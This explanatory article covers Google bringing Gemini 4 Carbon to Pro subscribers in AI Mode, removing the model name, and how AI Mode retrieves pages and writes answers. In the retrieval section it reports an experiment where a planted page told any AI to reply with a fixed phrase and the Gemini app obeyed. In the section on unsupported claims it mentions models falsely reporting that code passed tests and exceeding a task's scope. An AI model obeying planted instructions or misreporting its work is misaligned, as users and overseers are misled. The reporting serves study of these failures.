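# Gemini 4 Carbon for Pro subscribers in Google's AI Mode, and the removal of the model name

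## What Google changed in November 2026

In mid-November 2026 Google changed two things in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in generated prose with links and accepts follow-up questions. Subscribers to the Google AI Pro plan, which costs about $20 a month in the United States, could now choose Gemini 4 Carbon to write their answers. Carbon was then Google's strongest AI model, and five days earlier Google had made it available in AI Mode only to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, a plan that starts at $100. At about the same time, Google removed the model's name from the header at the top of the AI Mode page, so users could no longer see there which Gemini model they had selected.

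Google seems not to have formally announced either change. Nearly all the public evidence comes from one article by Search Engine Roundtable (2026), a trade news site about search engines. The article is based on one user's screenshots and two short replies from a Google vice president.

### AI Mode, Gemini and the two plans

AI Mode has its own tab in Google Search, beside Images, Videos and Shopping. It responds to a question with a written answer and supporting links instead of ordinary Search's ranked list of pages. According to PPC Land, a trade site on digital advertising, Google launched it on March 5, 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States, opened it to all American adults that May, and had expanded it to more than 200 countries and territories by October. AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary results for some searches, are a separate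 feature, and Google may use different models for them.

The size of AI Mode depends heavily on what one counts. Google reported more than one billion monthly active users in May 2026. Datos, a firm that measures browsing through clickstream data (records of the pages people visit), put AI Mode below 0.2% of desktop search events in the United States in the first quarter of the year. PPC Land reports both figures and notes that nobody has reconciled them, but both could be right. Google's monthly count covers phones and users worldwide, and it includes anyone who opened AI Mode once, perhaps to ask a follow-up to an AI Overview. Datos counted individual searches on American desktops, so occasional users add little to its figure. AI Mode had a little over 75 million daily users in February 2026, which fits this explanation. Even if that number had doubled by May, it would have been less than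 a sixth of the monthly total.

None of these figures separates paying subscribers from everyone else, so they don't show how many people the Carbon change could have reached. They do suggest that many people try AI Mode but far fewer use it every day. According to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the company's third-quarter earnings call that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones, and one in five involves voice, images or documents.

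Gemini is Google's family of large language models, the programs that write the answers. It is also the name of an app, an assistant that people use outside Search. Access to a model in the app does not include access to it in AI Mode. For example, when Google released the model Gemini 4 Neon in November, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* offered it to Pro and Ultra subscribers in the app but not in AI Mode. Neon reached AI Mode in December.

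AI Mode uses a default model unless the user chooses another. Users on an eligible plan can switch models from the menu in the "Ask anything" bar. Carbon appears there as "4 Carbon", according to Free Press Journal's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search*.

Opening Carbon to Pro subscribers lowered the minimum US price of using it in AI Mode from $100 a month to $20. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* lists Pro at $20 a month and Ultra at $100 or more. Google (2026) sells Ultra in two tiers, at $100 and $200, and reserves some extra products for the more expensive one, but subscribers to either tier already had access to Carbon in AI Mode. The gap between plans is similar in Italy, where Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon arriva in Google AI Mode, ma non per tutti* (2026) lists Pro at 21.99 euros and Ultra at 99.99.

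The "Pro" in the plan's name is unrelated to the "Pro" in older model names such as Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 4 models are named after chemical elements, and four of them have reached AI Mode. Google's *See what 14 builders are making with Gemini 4 models* describes Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in one line each. Argon is the oldest of the four and less advanced than Carbon, but Google still considered Argon the better choice for most ordinary tasks when it released Carbon widely, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*.

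| Model | What Google recommends it for | Arrival in AI Mode (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Most everyday coding and knowledge work | October 13, Pro and Ultra plans |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | The hardest reasoning, and long jobs with many steps | November 10, Ultra plan; November 14–15, Pro plan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Quick answers and everyday coding | November 12, everyone, as the default model |
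| Gemini 4 Neon | Work that needs nearly Carbon's ability at higher speed | December 3, Pro and Ultra plans |

### The week of November 10

*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Carbon on October 28 as Google's strongest model, and Google at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. On Tuesday, November 10, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Carbon came to Search the same day, but only for Ultra subscribers. Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, and Rajan Patel, its vice president of engineering for Search, each posted the news on X that day and named the Ultra plan. Search Engine Roundtable reprinted both posts.

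Keverenge (2026) pointed out in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that Google had given no timeline for bringing Carbon to cheaper plans, and Free Press Journal said it was unclear whether those plans would get it at all.

Two days later, on Thursday, November 12, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced a new model for all Search users worldwide. Hydrogen became AI Mode's default that day, and Google also began using it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews. Nick Fox, the senior vice president who oversees Search, called it Search's biggest model improvement yet in a post that appears in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Gets Major Upgrade With Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. Google did not name the model that Hydrogen replaced, but Infobae's *Google puso en su buscador un nuevo modelo de IA* (2026), citing PPC Land, reported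 that it was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had been in AI Mode since September 2. Hydrogen was the third Gemini 4 model to come to Search in 30 days and the only free one of the three.

For most people, Hydrogen was the bigger change that week because it affected their answers without their having to select it. Pro subscribers got it along with everyone else, but Google's help page did not yet list Carbon for them. Search Engine Journal's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* reports that at 1:55 p.m. Eastern time that Thursday, the help page for AI Mode listed Carbon as an option for Ultra subscribers aged 18 or over.

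Over the weekend of November 14 and 15, Carbon appeared in the model menu of at least one Pro subscriber, and the model name disappeared from the header. Barry Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable, reported both changes on Monday, November 16.

### Screenshots and two replies

Gagan Ghotra, a search specialist, noticed the change and posted screenshots of AI Mode on X. One showed the old header, which included the name of a Gemini model; the new header read only "AI Mode". Carbon had also appeared in Ghotra's model menu, and he wrote that Google seemed to be rolling it out to the Pro plan as well.

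Five days after Google had reserved Carbon for Ultra subscribers, it appeared in the menu for Pro subscribers. Patel said this was "not a bug." He said Google had also removed the model name intentionally, but his team was considering how to bring back some indicator of the selected model.

Google published a blog post for each of that week's two earlier releases, Carbon for Ultra and Hydrogen for everyone, and Stein and Patel both promoted them on X. There appears to be no blog post, unprompted X post by a Google executive, or report by a second outlet about Carbon on the Pro plan or the change to the header. PPC Land had already complained that Google can replace the system that writes AI Mode's answers and tell the public only through an executive's personal social media post. Its example was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Stein announced on X in August when it became an option for Pro and Ultra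 subscribers. In November, Google confirmed the change because somebody else had posted a picture of it.

Still, the evidence for the basic facts is good. Patel is in charge of engineering for Search, so he should know whether a new menu entry is deliberate, and he answered in public under his own name. His replies and the screenshots establish that at least one Pro subscriber had Carbon in AI Mode by November 15, that Google intended this, and that Google removed the model name on purpose.

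The extent of the change is much less certain. Ghotra wrote that Google seemed to be "rolling out" Carbon, a phrase that usually means switching a feature on for some accounts first and others later. Schwartz wrote more firmly that Google "has rolled out" Carbon and that it is "now live" for Pro subscribers. Patel's reply, "Not a bug", doesn't support the stronger wording, because it would be true whether Google had reached every Pro account that day or one in a hundred. Patel did not mention countries either. Google had limited Carbon for Ultra subscribers to supported countries and personal Google accounts. The same conditions probably applied to Pro, but nobody at Google is on record as saying so.

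Google's own later posts make this harder to settle. *See what 5 builders are making with Gemini 4 Carbon*, published in the week after Schwartz's report, ended with a list of places to use the model. The list included AI Mode for Ultra subscribers but did not mention Pro. The post about 14 builders, from around the start of December, had the same restriction. Both posts were meant to show what people had built with the models, and whoever compiled the availability notes probably reused the wording of November 10. It is less likely that Google had withdrawn Carbon from Pro subscribers or had never got beyond a trial. The head of Search engineering had directly answered a question about this change, and that answer deserves more weight than a note at the end of a post.

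Ghotra's screenshots and Patel's reply concern only AI Mode. Google's lists also reserve Carbon for Ultra subscribers in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, its coding tool, and no report contradicts the lists on those two products. It seems, then, that a Pro subscriber paying $20 a month could use Carbon in Search but could not choose it in the Gemini app.

It is also unclear whether every Pro subscriber qualified, because Patel did not say in his reply whether he meant all of them or only those who pay. Google evidently distinguishes between the two, since the post about 14 builders offers Neon to "paid" Pro and Ultra subscribers in Antigravity but to "all" of them in the Gemini app. Subscribers who don't pay are presumably on a free trial.

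The exact start is uncertain by a few days. It was no earlier than November 10, when Google made its announcement. The help page that Search Engine Journal read on November 12 suggests that it was probably that afternoon or later, if Google kept the page up to date, which its later lists give some reason to doubt. Patel's reply, dated November 15, sets the latest date, though the date on a copied X post can depend on the time zone: Stein's post about Neon went up on December 3 in the United States, but the copy in Punto Informatico's article is dated December 4. There is no such early limit for the change to the header. Ghotra's screenshots show that the name was gone by that weekend, but not how long it had been gone or whether Google removed it in the same update that brought Carbon to his menu.

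## How AI Mode builds an answer and what the chosen model does

The model menu changes one part of AI Mode, the Gemini model, which interprets the question, generates the searches that supply the facts, affects which links appear, and writes the answer. The index of web pages and the systems that rank them are shared across Google Search, and nothing Google has published suggests that choosing Carbon over Hydrogen changes either.

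Suppose someone in Leeds asks AI Mode, "Is a heat pump cheaper to run than a new gas boiler in a 1930s house, how noisy is it, and can we still get a grant?"

### From one question to many searches

Google says on its help page that AI Mode sometimes shows only a set of links, when there is not enough confidence that a written answer would be good or helpful. At launch, this was more likely with current events, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025).

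The heat pump question should get a written answer. To write one, the model first has to find three requests in one sentence and work out that "it" means the heat pump and not the boiler. Models differ in how well they do this. Google's claims for Hydrogen, which Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, include better handling of typos, very specific requests and questions with several parts. If the model takes "it" to mean the boiler, the answer will describe the boiler's noise even if every later step works perfectly.

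The model then generates a set of related searches, which run at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. For the heat pump question, the searches might look like this (an illustration, not a record of what AI Mode ran):

- heat pump vs gas boiler running costs UK
- heat pump efficiency in an uninsulated 1930s house
- how loud is an air source heat pump at night
- heat pump grant England who qualifies
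- current gas and electricity prices per unit

In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model turns the question into short searches about herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention, of the kind people used to type themselves.

Google does not seem to have published the average number of searches AI Mode runs per request. Nick Fox has said it can run tens, hundreds or even thousands, according to PPC Land. Google's documentation mentions only "one or more", and Hydrogen ran three in an outside test described below. These figures could all be right, since a question about one small company needs far fewer searches than a comparison of heating systems. Fox's "thousands" probably describes rare cases.

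The model generates the searches, so changing the model can change them, which may be the menu's most important effect. A model that left out the last search on the list above might compare running costs using energy prices from an old article, and the answer would be just as well written.

Users who don't pick a model from the menu may also get different models for different questions. In November 2025 Google began automatically sending the hardest AI Mode questions to Gemini 3 Pro, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025) reported. By September 2026 the menu had an "Auto" entry, but Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode* noted that Robby Stein's announcement did not name the models Auto uses.

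### Google's claims for Hydrogen

When Google made Hydrogen the default on November 12, it said the new model had improved fan-out. Google said Hydrogen would search all relevant subtopics of a question and show people a broader range of links. Rajan Patel promised "even more links" on X. Search Engine Journal noted that neither Google's post nor Stein's thread included a count of links or sites.

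Infobae added that Google had published no speed figures or comparative tests, and cited the technology site Ars Technica's reminder that Google had made similar promises about links before. In a March 2025 explainer, Google said that newer models were finding more supporting pages than had been possible before, and that November it said Gemini 3 would let fan-out perform even more searches. These claims may all be true. Google says it runs live A/B tests, which compare the old and new versions on real users, before any significant model change in Search. So it very likely has the numbers and chose not to publish them.

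It is also unclear what "before" refers to. Infobae reported that Hydrogen replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash, but that may not be true for most users. In September, Search Engine Journal reported that Google had added 3.8 Flash only as an option for Pro and Ultra subscribers, and the last default change it had covered was the move to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Google may have made 3.8 Flash the default later without announcing it. Otherwise, most users went straight from 3.5 Flash to Hydrogen, which would help explain why Fox called the upgrade Search's biggest model improvement yet. The change was smaller for anyone who had been choosing 3.8 Flash from the menu.

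Stein did not define the "hardest questions" that Hydrogen now handles in AI Overviews, or name the model that handles the rest. So if the person in Leeds got an AI Overview for the heat pump question in ordinary Search, they could not tell from Google's announcement whether Hydrogen had written it.

### Where the pages come from

Google's core ranking systems retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from the Search index, according to the company's guide. A page qualifies only if Google can show a snippet of it in ordinary results and the site's owner has not opted out of the generative features. AI Mode can also draw on other Google data, such as product listings and the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.

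Some search specialists doubt that AI Mode uses the same retrieval system as ordinary Search. They point to the judge's decision on remedies in the US antitrust case against Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google FastSearch Is Faster Than Google Search* quotes the judge as writing that Google grounds its Gemini models with a technology called FastSearch. FastSearch retrieves fewer documents than full Search, so it returns a short ranked list of results more quickly, but the results are of lower quality.

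FastSearch relies on a set of ranking signals called RankEmbed. PPC Land describes RankEmbed as a model that places queries and documents in one mathematical space and measures how close they are in meaning. Links from other websites, a traditional sign of authority, do not count in the same way. If AI Mode retrieves pages this way, a page that ranks well in ordinary Search might never reach the model that writes the answer.

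The judge's passage refers to Gemini models in general and does not mention AI Mode. The evidence about AI Mode comes mainly from two experiments that Dan Petrovic, of the Australian search agency DEJAN, published in May 2025. In one, he deleted a page from his own site, restored it, and asked AI Mode to fetch it. AI Mode reported a 404 error, the code for a missing page, although ordinary Search still had the page indexed and ranking. AI Mode had reported the same error before he deleted the page.

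In the other experiment, Petrovic published a page containing the phrase "I know kung-fu" and an instruction to any AI to reply with only those words. Once Google had indexed the page, the Gemini app returned the phrase, but AI Mode showed no sign of having access to the page. Petrovic concluded that AI Mode reads from a "proprietary content store" separate from the search index.

The experiments don't establish that conclusion. Petrovic asked AI Mode to open particular addresses rather than find pages through a search, and it could be bad at the first task while still searching the normal index. Lorenzo Schiff, a search technologist quoted by PPC Land, thought it more likely that AI Mode has its own layer for retrieving and serving pages, which differs in how up to date its pages are. He noted that Google's documentation still ties AI Mode's links to indexed pages. Another commenter, Ryan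 Anderson, suggested that FastSearch might work on top of the same index.

Either of these readings fits the evidence better than a wholly separate store, and both are compatible with Google's account. The judge described RankEmbed as a set of search ranking signals, so Google could truthfully write that its ranking systems retrieve the pages and still be using FastSearch. PPC Land noted in a later overview of AI Mode that Google has not confirmed that AI Mode uses FastSearch. AI Mode probably uses some faster form of retrieval, and FastSearch is the obvious candidate, but nobody outside Google has shown this.

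The dispute matters most for facts that have just changed. PPC Land reported two examples from the comments on a LinkedIn post about Petrovic's experiments. One practitioner wrote that AI Overviews still showed old content weeks after a page update, and another said a new site took 18 days to appear in AI Mode. If the heat pump grant changed last week, a delay like that could make the answer wrong, whichever model wrote it. As far as the public evidence goes, two models that sent the same searches would get the same pages back, though in practice they may send different searches.

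### How much comes from the pages

The model now writes the answer using the retrieved material, a technique called grounding, but it can also draw on what it learned in training. In the heat pump answer, the grant amount and current energy prices need to come from recent pages, while the model could rely on its training to explain why a poorly insulated house takes more energy to heat.

Automatic checks then run on the answer before the user sees it. Google described them in a document on attribution in late November, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* quotes at length. The checks compare the answer's claims with web results, data feeds and the Knowledge Graph, and they can block an answer on a sensitive topic where reliable sources disagree. Before and after each model update, Google also tests whether sources support individual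 claims, which suggests that some models stick to their sources better than others.

In November 2026, Petrovic tried to separate what the models had learned in training from what they retrieved through search. DEJAN's *Google's AI Mode model knows little on its own* reports the results. He asked Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon about his own agency, first with search off. He asked each model ten times to list the top ten products or services it associated with the site dejan.ai.

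None of Hydrogen's ten product lists included a DEJAN product. They contained general services, such as SEO consulting (helping sites rank well in search engines), that would fit almost any similar agency. Argon listed two real products, Algoroo and LinkBERT, and Carbon listed LinkBERT. Carbon also included Petrovic in nine of its ten lists, usually near the top. When Petrovic asked what the site was about, Hydrogen's answer was, by its own account, based on the web address, and Argon's got his first name wrong.

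With search on, Hydrogen ran three queries and described the agency in detail, including its registered company name, its app and several of the app's 27 tools. Petrovic then gave each model the agency's home page to read. All three wrote nearly the same sentence about it.

This is one agency's test of its own brand, and DEJAN sells services and software to companies that worry about how AI describes them. Petrovic judged the accuracy himself. He also seems to have tested the models through Google's developer tools, whereas Search uses a customized version of Gemini, so Hydrogen may behave somewhat differently in AI Mode. The choice of subject matters even more, because a fast model is unlikely to retain much from its training about a small Australian agency. The same test on heat pumps would surely have produced a good deal of correct information from training alone.

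Even so, the difference between no products in ten lists and a detailed description after three searches is unlikely to be due to chance. For obscure or recent facts, nearly everything specific in an AI Mode answer probably comes from retrieval. The test can't show what percentage of the content comes from retrieval across all answers.

It also bears on what a subscriber gains by changing models. Carbon and Argon recalled slightly more than Hydrogen, but that advantage disappeared once all three were given the same page. However, summarizing one home page is a very easy writing task. The heat pump answer has to reconcile several sources, some of them outdated or promotional, which leaves much more room for a stronger model to do better. Each model would also have generated its own searches, so they might not have been working from the same pages.

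### Links, and the answers that had none

Google's systems choose which supporting links to display by weighing relevance and quality against page layout and the variety of sources. The model also affects which links appear. In its 2025 explainer, Google said it was training its models to determine when and how to link, for example by adding a link when the user probably wants to book tickets. It also said that AI Mode and AI Overviews would likely show different links for the same query, partly because AI Mode used more advanced models. In a March 2026 interview summarized by Search Engine Roundtable, Stein said Google had taught its models how to link to sources.

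A bigger difference appeared when Google added Gemini 3.8 Flash to the menu in September. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Gemini 3.8 Flash Not Link Friendly*, reported that Gagan Ghotra had tried many searches with it and that none of the answers he posted had links or citations. Schwartz did not know why. When Argon arrived on October 13, its answers had links. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) contrasted them with the 3.8 Flash release and quoted Ghotra's joke that Google had "made sure" of the links this time.

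The screenshots are good evidence that some answers from 3.8 Flash had no links, but they don't show how common this was or what caused it. Ghotra used broad questions, the kind people ask when they start looking into a subject, and a model can often answer those without searching. If 3.8 Flash ran fewer searches for them, it would have had fewer pages to link to. A display fault could also explain the missing links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Bug Removes Links & Citations* (2026) reports that some AI Overviews lost their links in February and that Patel confirmed this was a bug.

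To be sure that the model was responsible, someone would have had to put the same questions to the default model on the same day, and neither article mentions such a comparison. It would also have needed several attempts, because AI Mode can treat similar queries differently. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Navigational Site Feature* reported that Patel was unsure in December whether "non-determinism" (variation with no change in the input) explained why some searches for a company's name produced a card for its website but no written answer.

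Still, Google's statements show that the model affects linking, and the September answers suggest how large the effect can be. A subscriber who picked 3.8 Flash for a better answer could get one with no sources to check. The person in Leeds would then see a figure for the grant but no link to the page that explains who qualifies.

### Follow-up questions

After reading the answer, the person might ask, "What if we insulate the walls first?" That question does not mention heat pumps, boilers or the age of the house, so AI Mode is supposed to carry those details over from the earlier question and use them to form new searches. Google's example is a comparison of cats and dogs followed by "Which one lives longer?" The second answer should still be about both animals.

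Google attributes this to the model's ability to recognize how consecutive questions relate, so it can also change with the menu choice. When Argon came to AI Mode, Fox and Stein said it was better at following instructions in back-and-forth conversations, but again gave no figures. Google also warns that context may not fully carry over after several follow-ups, or may carry over into a question that the user meant to be separate. If the model drops the context here, the new searches may be about wall insulation in general, and the answer may not cover whether the heat pump is cheaper to run.

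## What Carbon adds for someone searching

Carbon spends longer on a question before it answers. Like other current models, it first writes out its reasoning, most of which the user never sees, and longer reasoning takes more time and computing power. Google says Carbon can explore thoroughly, reason deeply and run "extended verification loops", which presumably means that it checks its work and tries again when it finds a mistake. In a search, it might compare the retrieved pages, redo a calculation, or check whether its draft meets all of the user's conditions.

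Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican on a bicycle, published how many tokens and how much time each Gemini 4 model needed. The thinking level setting controls how much a model reasons.

| Thinking level | Carbon | Argon | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,153 tokens, 1 min 34 s | 10,177 tokens, 1 min 21 s | 2,996 tokens, 10 s |
| Medium | 11,020 tokens, 1 min 53 s | 11,090 tokens, 1 min 32 s | 3,964 tokens, 17 s |
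| High | 20,305 tokens, 4 min 11 s | 17,158 tokens, 2 min 29 s | 5,311 tokens, 19 s |

At the high level, Carbon took 13 times as long as Hydrogen because it wrote nearly four times as many tokens and produced each one more slowly. Carbon's drawing cost about five times as much and was much better. At medium, Carbon's default, Carbon and Argon wrote almost the same number of tokens and finished 21 seconds apart.

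These are single drawings made through Google's developer tools, and the code for a drawing is longer than most search answers, so AI Mode users won't necessarily wait four minutes. Google doesn't seem to have said which thinking level Carbon uses in AI Mode. The level matters because Hydrogen, on an extra-high setting that Carbon lacks, wrote 31,477 tokens and drew a far better pelican. Part of what a subscriber gains from Carbon may therefore come from the amount of reasoning rather than the model itself.

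Google recommends Argon over Carbon for most coding and knowledge work. According to Free Press Journal, Google's help page for AI Mode similarly recommends Carbon for harder queries and the Auto and Fast options for quick everyday ones. Most searches are much easier than professional knowledge work, so Google's advice suggests that few of them need Carbon.

### What Google's executives promised

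When Carbon reached AI Mode on November 10, Robby Stein promised "deeper reasoning & better instruction following". Rajan Patel wrote that it understood people's intent better, which would allow "deeper back and forth convos". Neither post, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 4 Carbon Now In Google Search AI Mode*, included any numbers, and both sound a lot like the Argon announcement four weeks earlier.

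The promise of deeper reasoning has the best support. Carbon scores 60 and Hydrogen 54 on the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests, according to Google's comparison table, which Willison reproduced. Carbon also did well on financial research, which is closer to what people do in a search engine. It matched the best model tested on a benchmark from Hebbia and ranked first among 23 model configurations on one from Balyasny Asset Management, according to The Tribune's *Gemini 4 Carbon opens to developers, enterprises with advanced AI capabilities*.

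Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a Google post that also covers a test of how well Google's models extract data from scientific papers. The models had to find measurements and other details in 1,036 papers, and Google compared the results with datasets that experts had compiled by hand. Carbon scored 0.65 out of 1, and Neon scored 0.63 at about a third of the cost per paper.

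None of these tests took place in Search, but they are varied enough that Carbon very probably reasons better than Hydrogen about hard searches too. Its advantage over Neon is doubtful. Neon scores 61 on the same index, one point above Carbon, and Google also rates it as faster. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* reported that when Neon came to AI Mode in December, Patel promised both "frontier-level performance" and fast responses to complicated questions. Carbon may therefore have been the clear choice for Pro subscribers with hard questions for less than three weeks.

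The evidence on instruction following is less direct. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) lists a 26% reduction in actions beyond the scope of a task and a 29% reduction in "under-service", which presumably means doing less than the user asked. The first figure mostly concerns agents, which might edit a file they were only supposed to read. A search answer can't overstep in that way, but it can ignore a price limit or recommend a shop in the wrong city, and the published figures don't show how often Carbon does either.

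Free Press Journal described the third promise as longer conversations, although Patel's word was "deeper". The most relevant published result comes from GraphWalks, a test in which the model traces paths through a long list of network connections in its prompt. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports scores of 96.2% for Carbon and 84.2% for "Gemini 4 Astra", evidently a mistake for Argon.

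This should help in a conversation where the model has to keep track of earlier questions, its own answers and the pages behind them. But a few follow-up questions produce far less text than such tests use, and Argon may already handle that amount. If AI Mode loses track of earlier questions because the system passes on only part of the conversation, a model that is better at reading long texts won't fix it.

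### Unsupported claims

Google found that Carbon made roughly half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests, which is probably the most important result for someone searching. Help Net Security reports that Carbon also points out missing information and checks sources for discrepancies before it acts on unclear instructions. In AI Mode, that could mean telling the user that two pages give different prices instead of just picking one.

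Search answers may not have improved as much. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, linked Carbon's lower fabrication rate to "live coding environments with our own teams", so many of the unsupported claims may have been about the model's own work, such as a report that a program had passed its tests when it hadn't. A model that makes fewer of these will probably also produce search answers with fewer invented facts, but not necessarily half as many. The benefit also depends on the starting rate. A fall from ten bad claims in a hundred to five would make a real difference to users, but few would notice a fall from one in a hundred to one in two hundred.

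In its December 1 post, Google described a tool that comes closer to what AI Mode does. It reads a cited scientific paper and decides whether the paper supports the claim attached to it. A reader who follows a link from an AI Mode answer makes much the same check. According to Releasebot, Carbon's verdicts were right 86% of the time, which Google considered about as good as the agreement between human raters allows. Carbon was therefore wrong about one time in seven even though it had the paper to read, but people also find these claims hard to judge.

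Artificial Analysis also ranked Carbon first on its test of factual recall and hallucination, with a score of 54 on a scale from -100 to +100 (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). The ranking matters less in AI Mode, where most specific facts come from retrieved pages rather than the model's memory.

### Why the coding scores say little about search

Many of Carbon's most striking results are in programming and computer security. It scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, and its success rate at writing secure code was more than twice Argon's. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Carbon vs Argon* warns that the second result does not mean Carbon is twice as capable at everything.

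On a programming task, the model can often check its work by running the code, and try again if it fails. Google's teams have watched Carbon do this for days. More reasoning is very useful when the model can test its work this way, but a search answer has no equivalent test. If the model relies on an outdated page, no error appears, and rereading the page won't reveal the problem. Google also ran its security evaluations without the guardrails that restrict the public version, so those scores may not describe how a subscriber's Carbon would handle the same tasks.

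A direct comparison of Carbon and Hydrogen inside AI Mode would be much more useful, but there doesn't seem to be one. Dan Petrovic tested both models, but apparently not in AI Mode.

### Two questions about heating

Suppose the person in Leeds now asks, "How much is the heat pump grant in England?" The answer is one number on a government page. If AI Mode retrieves the current page, Hydrogen can copy the number within seconds. Carbon can do the same but would probably take longer.

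If the retrieved page is out of date, Carbon is unlikely to have the newer information from training. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's documentation, puts the end of Argon's training knowledge at March 2026. Carbon came out only two weeks after Argon, so its knowledge probably ends around the same time, too early to include a change to the grant in October. Carbon's source checking helps only if the search also returns a page with the new amount.

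The same person might instead ask, "Would a heat pump or a new gas boiler cost us less to run over ten years, if we can't insulate the walls until next year and the outdoor unit has to go under a bedroom window?" The model then has to combine several facts, and a mistake in one can reverse the answer.

In this example, which uses invented round numbers, the house needs 12,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year, gas costs 6 pence per kilowatt-hour and electricity costs 24. A gas boiler that turns 90% of its fuel into heat would cost £800 a year to run. A manufacturer states on its page that its heat pump delivers four units of heat for each unit of electricity, which would bring the cost down to £720. But if the pump delivers only three in a house without wall insulation, it would cost £960, which is more than the boiler.

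A careful answer would calculate the first year separately from the next nine, rather than use the manufacturer's figure for all ten, because insulation reduces the heat the house needs and may also let the pump run more efficiently. It would also check whether the quietest suitable model is as efficient as the one in the calculation. Carbon's extra reasoning should help with this kind of work, but the sums still need checking. Tom's Guide's *Google’s Gemini 4 Carbon can do 5 things* advises people who give Carbon their household bills to verify the totals themselves.

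A chemistry experiment gives some idea of how much the model matters compared with the search. Google asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon and Carbon to identify 100 compounds from the masses of the fragments they break into, according to its November 25 account on Releasebot. Without internet access, all three models identified fewer than 4% of the compounds. When they could go online but had to write their own search scripts, Argon and Carbon identified between two-thirds and three-quarters, while Flash identified fewer than a quarter. With ready-made tools for searching the chemical databases and analyzing the results, all three succeeded in about 97% of attempts.

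The stronger models had a large advantage when they had to work out how to find the information, and almost none when good tools did that for them. AI Mode falls between these cases because Google supplies the search engine but the model writes the queries. For the grant, the right search is obvious, so changing the model should make little difference. The heating comparison needs a less obvious search, for the pump's efficiency in an uninsulated house, and Carbon is more likely to run it.

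Some information the household needs, such as a local installer's quote or the condition of the walls, isn't on the web. Carbon can't find these details however long it reasons, but its answer may be more likely than a faster model's to include a note that they are missing.

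## How Carbon reached Pro subscribers

Google released Carbon to selected cybersecurity teams on October 28, to Ultra subscribers and paying developers on November 10, and to Pro subscribers in AI Mode by November 15. Google explained why the security teams went first, but it doesn't seem to have said why Pro subscribers got it later than Ultra subscribers.

### Cyber defenders first

Carbon is unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) reports that Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, and 71% on CWE-bench, which tests whether it can repair a flaw at its root. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and 68% respectively, according to Hindustan Times. Carbon's lead was much bigger in attacking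 software than in fixing it, which helps explain Google's caution.

Such a model can help both a hospital and a criminal find weaknesses in the hospital's network. Google's response is the Fairwind Program, which gives approved organizations early access to its strongest models for security work. Flynn (2026) announced the program, with more than 650 partners, on September 2 in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The program gives priority to governments, makers of widely used software, and operators of essential services such as hospitals, power grids and banks.

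Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes strict rules for access to the model. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. A partner may give access only to its internal security teams, must track how they use the model, and may not share or resell it. The teams may simulate attacks they have permission to carry out, reverse-engineer software, and analyze malware, but only for defense or academic research.

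Only a subset of the defenders in the program got Carbon at first, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*, Sundar Pichai wrote that some would get access that week and more before the wider release.

Google has given two reasons for letting defenders use Carbon first. According to Flynn, they need time to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools. Google DeepMind also posted on October 28 that feedback from defenders would help it improve Carbon's guardrails before more people could use the model.

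Defenders are well placed to give that feedback. To check whether a flaw is dangerous, a security team may ask the model to write a working attack, and the request can look exactly like a criminal's. If guardrails block both requests, the model becomes much less useful for defense, but allowing both helps the criminal. Defenders make such requests as part of their job, so they can tell Google when it has blocked too much or too little.

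The timetable fits the second reason better. Google released Carbon more widely 13 days after announcing it, which is enough time to collect complaints and adjust some filters, but very little for a hospital to find flaws, test the repairs and install them across its network. Google had also released Argon more widely 13 days after announcing it for defenders, so the interval may reflect a release schedule as much as what the tests found. Google doesn't seem to have said what the defenders reported about Carbon or what it changed as a result.

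Carbon has the same general safeguards as Argon. Hindustan Times lists safety measures in training, systems that look for misuse during use, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and protection against prompt injection.

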